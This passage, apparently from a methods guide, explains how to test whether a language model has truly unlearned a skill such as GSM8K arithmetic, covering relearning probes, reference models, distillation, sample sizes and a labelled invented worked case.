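The unlearned model reaches 60% after 100 steps and the reference after 400, so savings are 1 − 100 ÷ 400, or 0.75. With a target of 36%, which they reach after 20 and 200 steps, savings would be 1 − 20 ÷ 200, or 0.90. Because the result depends on the target, the developer should choose the target before seeing the curves.

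The reference model should lack only the skill in question. If it also understands text poorly, it will be slow to learn word problems for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, and the savings estimate will be too high.

### Four kinds of forgetting

Without a reference model, a developer can still test whether retraining restores the original score. Xu and colleagues divide forgetting into four kinds, according to whether it is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. It is reversible if retraining brings the forget-set score back to about its original level, and catastrophic if unlearning made scores collapse on both the forget set and the retain set. In the examples below, Yi-6B scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set before unlearning.

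| Kind of forgetting | Method | After unlearning (forget set, retain set) | After retraining (forget set, retain set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, not catastrophic | RMU, low learning rate | 48.9%, 58.6% | 79.8%, 64.6% |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 9.1%, 6.2% | 80.0%, 65.0% |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | Gradient ascent, high learning rate | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.1%, 1.8% |
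| Irreversible, not catastrophic | Gradient ascent on selected parameters, with a retain loss | 27.8%, 51.4% | 31.5%, 53.5% |

Developers want the kind in the last row, which lasts and spares everything else. Xu and colleagues call their example only "seemingly" irreversible, and the caution is justified because they retrained that model on unrelated text, which is a weak probe. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The example model's accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by 14 percentage points, so the damage was substantial. They give no exact thresholds between the four kinds, and a model's category can change with the probe.

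### Unlearning mathematics and getting it back

Xu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B unlearn problems from NuminaMath-1.5, a large collection of mathematics problems, and tested it on MATH and GSM8K. The original model solved 9.0% of MATH and 80.1% of GSM8K. They used no retain set and retrained the model on all the problems it had unlearned.

| Requests and learning rate | Method | MATH after unlearning | MATH after retraining | GSM8K after unlearning | GSM8K after retraining |
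|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, at 0.000003 | Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| 6, at 0.000003 | NPO | 21.5% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 82.6% |
| 6, at 0.000003 | Random labels | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 83.3% |
| 6, at 0.000005 | Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| 6, at 0.000005 | NPO | 24.1% | 16.5% | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| 6, at 0.000005 | Random labels | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 77.2% |
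| 6, at 0.00003 | All three | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0–1.1% |
| 100, at 0.000005 | All three | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0–0.4% | 0.0% |

Gradient ascent lowered GSM8K accuracy to zero in all four settings. Retraining raised it to about 80% in two of them and left it at about zero in the other two. Accuracy right after unlearning therefore did not predict whether the model could recover.

There was no never-trained reference model, so some of the recovery could be new learning, though probably not most of it. A similar-sized model trained by Cobbe and colleagues on all 7,500 training problems solved only 20.6% of the GSM8K test. That model was older and weaker, but the gap between 20.6% and 83.2% is very large.

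Better evidence comes from Yi-6B. In one setting, gradient ascent on abstracts and code lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to zero, and retraining on the same texts raised it to 39.9%. These texts contain hardly any word problems, so retraining can't have taught the model to solve them, and it must have kept the skill while its score was zero.

The experiment behind the last two rows of the table had no test outside mathematics, so it can't distinguish a loss of mathematical skill from general damage to the model. Yi-6B's results suggest a general collapse. At the higher learning rate, 100 requests with gradient ascent lowered its GSM8K accuracy to zero and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 73.1% to 19.3%. Neither score recovered, and guessing among the five CommonsenseQA options would score 20%.

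The MATH results are hard to interpret. The model originally scored 9.0%, which is surprisingly low given that it solves 80.1% of GSM8K, and NPO raised the score to as much as 24.1%. Unlearning probably changed how the model wrote its answers so that the scoring program could parse more of them, since unlearning mathematics problems surely did not make the model better at mathematics.

### When retraining teaches the skill

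Feng and colleagues argue that a relearning probe can itself teach a model the knowledge it appears to recover. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each author, and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it knew nothing about these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

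Phi-1.5 may have become better at multiple-choice questions in general, or learned what the correct options tend to look like. It may also have learned patterns that the invented authors share. If the split separated any author's ten questions, the model could also have used facts from one question to answer another about the same author.

Feng and colleagues found that recovery on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark took fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. A probe in one format can therefore miss knowledge that a probe in another would find.

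Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers set and report an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information the probe may add. Bits give a rough measure. The answers to 1,000 four-option questions amount to 2,000 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits, so 100 training examples of 50 tokens each could hold up to 75,000 bits. The model will absorb far less than that, but the count is too crude to rule out that the probe taught it the answers.

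Training a never-trained reference on the same data is a more direct control, because the reference will also learn whatever is in the data. Retraining the original model helps too. It still has the skill, so if its score rises by five points, the data probably improve something else, such as how it presents its answers.

A developer can also retrain on one format and test on another. After a model unlearns GSM8K, for example, the developer could retrain it on bare sums and test it on word problems like Beth's. If its score on the word problems recovers much faster than the reference model's, familiarity with the format is unlikely to be the reason.

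Retraining on data with no arithmetic can give even stronger evidence. Suppose the developer retrains the model on short stories with reading questions, such as who baked the cookies, and its GSM8K score recovers. The stories can't have taught it to divide, but they may have taught it to engage with such stories again, which suggests that unlearning had mostly made it react to GSM8K's surface features.

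Large models learn arithmetic from so many sources that a true reference is often impractical to obtain. An easier substitute is an invented operation that no model has seen, such as interleaving the digits of two numbers, so that 96 and 16 give 9166. If the unlearned model needs 400 steps to learn this operation but only 50 to relearn division, it probably still has much of what division requires. The comparison is rough because the invented operation may be easier or harder to learn than division.

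### Models that never had the skill

Lee and colleagues could train a true reference for multiplication and division because their model was small. The original model had learned all four arithmetic operations. The reference was the same size and trained for the same 1,000 steps, but it learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division data.

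They then trained the original to imitate the reference, which is known as distillation. The imitation loss compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token:

loss = Σ P(token | reference) × log(P(token | reference) ÷ P(token | imitator))

The loss, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical, fell almost to zero on data that included multiplication and division. The original model therefore responded to those questions much as a model that had never learned either operation would. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the reference in the same way.

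All three models were then retrained for 500 steps on multiplication and division, mixed with English. The original relearned both operations quickly. The fresh model took much longer, about as long as the reference, and the order was the same at every learning rate. A second experiment gave the same result with Korean as the skill to remove and English as the skill to keep.

This is strong evidence that output alone cannot establish that a skill is gone. The two imitators behaved almost identically before retraining, so any test of their answers to questions like those in the training data would have given both the same result. Imitation changes the original model's output but creates little need to change the parameters it once used for multiplication. The fresh model never had such parameters and could not acquire them from the reference's output.

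The retraining data and the test both mixed equations with word problems, so the learning curves measure the combined recovery on both. The curves don't show whether retraining on equations alone would have restored performance on word problems.

Lee and colleagues turned their finding into an unlearning method. They made the original model unlearn multiplication and division, then distilled the result into a fresh model. The distilled model relearned the operations more slowly than the model that had only unlearned them, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference. How well this worked depended on the unlearning step. After unlearning with RMU, the original model still got 6.8% of multiplication and division questions right and only 62% of addition and subtraction questions. Training the original model to spread its probability evenly instead improved both results, and distillation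 then worked better too.

Distilling into a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 fully reinitializes it. Higher values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took more compute. For Korean, α = 0.2 already helped noticeably, whereas arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the skill, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

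In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prepare for removal during training. As in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, training on texts labelled with one topic can change only a small set of reserved parameters. The model also processes some of the other texts with those parameters switched off. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

They used this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, and compared it with two reference models. One was trained without biology articles, and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. They retrained every model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. Savings can be calculated from the number of steps this took.

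| Model | Steps needed | Savings against the broader filter | Savings against the biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Trained without biology and related articles | 350 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Reserved parameters set to zero | 350 | 0 | −0.08 |

RMU left the model with a head start of about 85%, whichever reference is used, so the model still had most of what it needed for biology. The model with reserved parameters had no head start at this target, but its predictions of biology text at first improved faster than those of the model trained without biology articles. Shilov and colleagues infer that some of the removal was superficial.

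Another experiment removed Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. The final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Converting loss into an equivalent number of training tokens makes it much easier to understand, but the measure relies on the model's output, so a model that merely suppressed its Spanish could also appear to have learned little.

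Shilov and colleagues did not test arithmetic, which may be harder to confine to a few parameters. Wikipedia articles have topic labels, but nobody would apply the label "mathematics" to most texts that teach division. Their method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does, but its success with Spanish and biology does not show that it would work for a skill spread so widely.

### Matching a retrained model

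The strict definition of unlearning also requires the model to behave like one retrained without the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods that use only the forget set, such as gradient ascent without a retain loss, cannot guarantee this for models trained on several datasets in turn.

The proof concerns two linear models trained on the same datasets in a different order, which leaves them with slightly different parameters. If both then go through t steps of gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference between them becomes

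difference after t steps = (I + M)^t × difference before, where M = (2η ÷ k) × XᵀX

Here η is the step size, X holds the k inputs in the forget set, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own would leave the difference unchanged. Every step multiplies the difference by a number greater than 1 in the directions that the forget set covers. If the difference grows by 10% per step, it will be about 117 times larger after 50 steps. The two models cannot both end up close to the same retrained model, and a method without access to the training order cannot correct for the difference.

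Language models showed a similar pattern. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, varied when the dataset to be unlearned appeared in the training order, and then unlearned it in the same way each time. Unlearning reduced GSM8K accuracy as a side effect, and the size of this loss varied by more than 20% with the order. Models were also slowest to unlearn what they had learned last. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the target answers by 7.9 when their dataset had come first, but by only 0.18 when it had come last.

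The proof does not apply to methods that use a retain set, and it does not rule out comparing how fast models relearn. But it makes any single reference model look somewhat arbitrary. A developer with the resources should train several references, each with the data in a different order, and report how much savings vary between them. In the Wikipedia experiment, the two references differed by 25 steps, so savings of 0.05 would have meant very little.

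### Why a collapsed model can look resistant

A model that produces gibberish has to relearn how to write sentences before it can show that it can divide, so it may need more retraining than the reference (negative savings) even if its parameters for division are intact. If models are ranked by relearning speed alone, the most damaged one can therefore be mistaken for the one that has unlearned the most.

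Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, give an example using TOFU's invented authors. They measured extraction strength, roughly the share of a memorised answer that the model can complete by itself, and utility, a score for performance on what the model should keep. They retrained each model on facts about the retained authors, the forgotten authors, or both. These are their results for Llama 3.2 1B.

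| Model | Utility before retraining | Extraction strength before retraining | After retained authors | After forgotten authors | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

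After retraining on the forgotten authors, the gradient-ascent model reached an extraction strength of only 0.153, compared with 0.420 for RMU. The gradient-ascent model was still badly damaged, with a utility of only 0.359, so its much greater apparent resistance could reflect that damage. Retraining on the retained authors raised its utility to 0.598 and its extraction strength to 0.284, although those data contained no facts about the forgotten authors. The same retraining left the reference's extraction strength at 0.063, so the facts had survived in the damaged model.

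The reference also helps answer Feng and colleagues' objection in this case. Retraining the reference on the forgotten authors raised its extraction strength by only 0.017, so the probe added very little new knowledge.

The distance unlearning moves a model's parameters is also an unreliable sign of lasting removal, since random noise can move them a long way and just break the model. Chen and colleagues compared this distance with a score that rises with changes to parameters important for the forget set and falls with changes to those important for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models that had not collapsed, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for their score, where −1 would perfectly predict which models recovered least.

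One way to correct for damage is to compare the model with a reference that is about as weak. The Wikipedia model with reserved parameters was slightly worse at general text than its two references, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison using earlier versions of the references that matched its performance. The model still took about as many steps to recover as the reference trained without biology articles, so general weakness is unlikely to be the main reason for its resistance to relearning.

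For arithmetic, a developer can first repair the unlearned model by training it on ordinary text that contains no calculations, and start counting relearning steps only once it reads and writes normally again. The reference model should get the same extra text. If the arithmetic score recovers during the repair, the skill was never gone. If it stays low, the developer can also compare how fast the unlearned and original models learn the invented operation, digit interleaving. If the unlearned model learns it as fast as the original does, general damage doesn't explain why it is slow to relearn division.

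## Reaching a verdict: a worked case with word problems

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn GSM8K and wants to know whether the skill is gone. The scores in this case are invented. Each test has 1,000 questions, and both the original and the unlearned model answered all of them.

| Test | Original model | Unlearned model | Chance | Relative drop | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
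| GSM8K test problems | 80% | 8% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| The same problems with new numbers | 76% | 10% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrases | 78% | 31% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Another set of word problems | 84% | 52% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K problems with four options | 85% | 70% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Bare equations | 95% | 90% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| General knowledge, four options | 62% | 61% | 25% | 0.03 | – |

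For the four-option version, the relative drop is (85 − 70) ÷ (85 − 25), or 0.25, and the transfer ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.90, or 0.28.

The developer also ran a relearning probe. The unlearned model reached 70% on GSM8K after 50 training examples, while a never-trained reference model needed 2,000. Savings, the share of training examples that the unlearned model did not need, are therefore 1 − 50 ÷ 2,000, or 97.5%.

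### From scores to a judgement

Changing the numbers in the problems hardly helps the model, so it has lost more than memorised answers. Paraphrasing the problems helps much more. The model solves 31% of the paraphrases but only 8% of the originals, although both require the same calculations with the same numbers. So it can solve at least 23% of the problems only when they are reworded.

The four-option score supports the same conclusion. If the model either works out the answer or guesses, a score of 70% means it works out 60% of the problems, because guessing on the other 40% adds 10 points. Some of that 60% may come from testing each option in turn, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

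If the developer set out to remove arithmetic (carrying out calculations), a score of 90% on the bare equations is enough to show that unlearning failed. But if the target was problem solving (working out which calculations a situation calls for), a successful procedure would produce the same score.

The other results don't depend on this choice. Paraphrases, new word problems and four-option problems all need both skills, so a model that had lost either one should fail them. This model solves a good share of each. Under both definitions, the best explanation is that it fails mainly when a problem closely resembles GSM8K.

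The relative drop of 0.38 on the other word problems could still mean that the model has lost some real skill, or that many of those problems also look like GSM8K. The very fast relearning makes a large loss of skill unlikely. Reading-comprehension questions about GSM8K's stories, such as how many people share Beth's cookies, would be a useful additional test, because a model that reacts to the look of the stories should fail those too.

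*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning, but far fewer on differently worded questions about the same claims. Forgetting also seemed stronger on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones. Guessing can't explain that difference, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options.

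### Five diagnoses and the claims they permit

In this table, control tasks are tasks that don't need the target skill. The example claims assume that the target was arithmetic.

| Diagnosis | Pattern of results | Claim that the evidence permits |
|---|---|---|
| Skill removed | Large drops on every version that needs the skill, little change on control tasks, savings near 0 | "The model fails at arithmetic in every format we tested, and relearns it about as slowly as a model that was never taught it." |
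| Dataset recognised | Large drops on the original items and close copies, much smaller drops on other tasks that need the skill | "The model fails at GSM8K problems and close variants, but still does arithmetic in other formats." |
| Output suppressed | Large drops on every version, but high savings or correct working in the reasoning traces | "The model no longer answers arithmetic problems correctly in the formats we tested, but it keeps much of what it needs to do so." |
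| General damage | Large drops on control tasks too | "Accuracy fell on GSM8K and on tasks that need no arithmetic, so we cannot say that the model lost arithmetic in particular." |
| Undecided | Too few tests or questions, or conflicting results | "Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80% to 8%. We do not know whether the model lost arithmetic." |

The invented case fits "dataset recognised". A paper could report it like this: "After unlearning, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80% to 8%. The model still solved 52% of word problems from another source and 90% of bare equations."

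Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether retraining reverses it and whether it damages the retain set. Under that classification, a model that recognises the dataset and a model that suppresses the skill everywhere can both count as reversible and not catastrophic. This table separates the two cases, which matters to users because only the first model will still split an invoice correctly.

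A developer who has tested only outputs should write that the model "no longer answers" the word problems, not that the skill was "removed." *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable causes confusion about what unlearning can do to satisfy the law. Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate one that lacked multiplication and division. It would have passed almost any output test, yet it quickly relearned both operations.

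A claim should also name the exact model, because the same procedure on the same data can produce a low transfer ratio in one model and a high one in another. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same material in six different orders. The material included two wordings of the same kind of response, and the researchers then applied gradient ascent to one wording. In four of the orders, only that wording became much less likely, but in the other two, both wordings did.

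### Changing the numbers

If the unlearned model had scored 9% on the paraphrases instead of 31%, and 12% on the other word problems instead of 52%, the transfer ratios would have risen to 0.98 and 0.95. The model would then fail written word problems from any source, so it could not be reacting only to GSM8K. But it would still choose the right option 70% of the time and relearn 40 times faster than the reference. If the target was problem solving, the diagnosis would change to "output suppressed". If the target was arithmetic, the procedure would have failed, because the results on the bare equations would still show that the model can calculate.

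Now suppose the four-option score had also fallen to 30%, close to guessing, and the unlearned model had needed 1,800 examples to reach 70%. The transfer ratio would then be 1.02 and savings would be 10%. This would be good evidence that the model had lost problem solving. Collapse can also make a model slow to relearn, but a collapsed model would not score 90% on equations and 61% on general knowledge. The developer should still check the reading questions before claiming this, since a model that can no longer understand short stories would produce much the same scores.

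The GSM8K score is 8% in all three versions of the case.

### How many problems are enough?

To estimate how many problems a developer needs to distinguish a transfer ratio of 0.7 from 1, assume that the chance score is zero and that the unlearned model solves only problems that the original model also solved. Let q be the share of those problems that it still solves in the original wording, and q′ the share in the changed version. The relative drops are then 1 − q and 1 − q′. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two scores. Adapted to this comparison, it becomes

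n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q(1 − q) + q′(1 − q′)] ÷ [s × (q′ − q)²]

Here n is the number of problems in each version and s is the original model's accuracy. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the invented case, q is 0.10 and s is 0.80. A transfer ratio of 0.7 would mean a relative drop of 0.63 on the changed version, so q′ would be 0.37:

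n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.233) ÷ (0.80 × 0.27²) ≈ 44

Only 44 problems per version are needed because unlearning lowered the original score so much. The number needed rises steeply if that drop is smaller or the ratio is closer to 1. These figures are for s = 0.80.

| Relative drop on the original items | Problems per version to tell 0.7 from 1 | Problems per version to tell 0.9 from 1 |
|---|---|---|
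| 0.90 | 44 | 296 |
| 0.50 | 209 | 1,953 |
| 0.20 | 765 | 7,545 |

A real example is much less favourable than the invented one. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, the selective method MAST produced a relative drop of only 0.18 from an original accuracy of 30%. With those figures, distinguishing a transfer ratio of 0.7 from 1 would take about 2,350 problems in each version.

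The transfer ratio is also hard to estimate when the original drop is small. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that if a ratio's denominator is not significantly different from zero, a correct confidence interval for the ratio is unbounded. MAST's weakest run had a net loss of four problems, which was not significant, so a transfer ratio calculated from it could have almost any true value, however many paraphrases the experimenters tested. To check whether a ratio differs from 1, a developer can instead test whether the two relative drops differ. Fieller's method, which Franz recommends, reduces to this test in this case.

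With 1,000 problems per version, the 95% interval for the paraphrase ratio of 0.67 is about 0.63 to 0.71. The interval for the new-number ratio of 0.96 is 0.93 to 1.00, so memorised answers may explain a small part of the original drop or none of it.

Several versions of one problem do not count as several independent problems. Miller uses the example of MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating its 2,500 questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points for one model, but grouping the translations of each problem raised it to 1.62. The 2,500 questions were therefore about as informative as 700 independent ones. The same applies to paraphrases, so testing 200 problems with one new wording each is usually better than testing 40 problems with five new wordings each.

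Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula for error bars, which relies on a normal approximation, makes them much too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. Unlearning produces the worst case, a score of zero. If a model solves none of 50 problems, the formula gives an error of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 6% would also solve none of them about one time in 20. The 44 problems in the calculation above are therefore a bare minimum.

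### Is general knowledge unharmed?

The fall from 62% to 61% on general knowledge looks negligible, and a significance test would probably not detect it, but it would be a mistake to conclude from such a result that unlearning did no damage. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examines the same mistake in claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. Of 16 such claims, none specified in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

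Singh recommends choosing a margin first, such as two percentage points, and claiming equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. The width of the interval depends on how many answers changed, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In Singh's data on compressed models, typically 14% of MMLU answers changed. If unlearning changed the same share in the invented case, the interval for the one-point drop would run from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.9, which extends past the two-point margin. With all 14,042 MMLU questions, the interval would run from a loss of 0.5 points to 1.5, and the developer could claim that any loss was under two points.

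An 80% chance of passing this test when there is no true difference takes about 3,000 MMLU questions, and more if unlearning changes more answers than compression does. Singh gives 2,164, but that many questions give only about a 60% chance, because the whole interval has to fall between both ends of the margin.

Even a precise result on general knowledge can miss damage elsewhere. In the MAST experiments, the original model scored 38.1% on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 37.6% after full gradient ascent, although it had lost more than a quarter of its score on the MATH subjects it was supposed to keep. A better set of controls includes tasks that resemble the target, such as reading-comprehension questions about short stories, and tasks that need several correct steps in a row.

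### Which tests to run first

A developer with little time or money should start with quick, cheap tests that could disprove the claim that the skill was removed. If the skill clearly shows up in one of them, the slower, more expensive tests are unnecessary.

1. **Check the scoring.** Read about 50 of the answers marked wrong. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer moved one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%, with exactly the same output.
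2. **Try the skill in a very different form.** Give both models about 100 bare equations and 100 word problems from another source.
3. **Run the control tasks.** Use reading questions in GSM8K's style and a test of general knowledge.
4. **Change the wording and format.** Paraphrases, code and other languages help to identify what the model reacts to. New numbers can wait, because they rarely change the result.
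5. **Retrain the model.** Run a relearning probe, preferably with a never-trained reference model.

The developer can also sort the wrong answers by type while reading them. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of error analysis for every benchmark, to see whether failures come from a weakness in the skill or from something else. A model that sets up Beth's problem correctly but divides wrongly has a different fault from one that refuses to answer.

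In the invented case, the developer could have stopped after the second step. On 100 word problems from another source, a score of 52% would have a margin of error of about 10 points, so even the low end would be far above the 8% on GSM8K. The relearning probe matters most when the model fails everything in the first four steps but its control scores don't drop, because suppression and removal then produce the same test results.

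### Without a reference model

Most developers won't have a never-trained reference model, but they don't need one to show that a skill is still there. A model that solves 90% of bare equations can do arithmetic, whatever another model would have scored. The verdict in the invented case would therefore be the same without the reference, but the developer couldn't calculate savings, and the 50 examples would be hard to interpret on their own.

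If the model fails every test, the developer needs the reference to claim removal. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses the same standard for relearning. It also checks whether each measure of knowledge can distinguish 30 models that had learned the target material from 30 that had not. If this is impractical for a large model, a developer could run the check on a few small ones and drop any arithmetic test on which the two groups score about the same.

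Without any reference, the developer can report suppression if the skill returns after training on text that contains no arithmetic. If the skill returns only after training on arithmetic, the cause is undecided, and the developer can write, "The model failed every arithmetic test we gave it, and 50 training examples restored its accuracy to 70%. We cannot say how much of this was new learning."

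If retraining does not restore the skill and the control scores remain high, the developer can report how much retraining was tried: "Accuracy stayed below 10% after training on 2,000 arithmetic problems." This is a stronger result than a low GSM8K score, but it applies only to the data, learning rates and amount of training that the developer tried.
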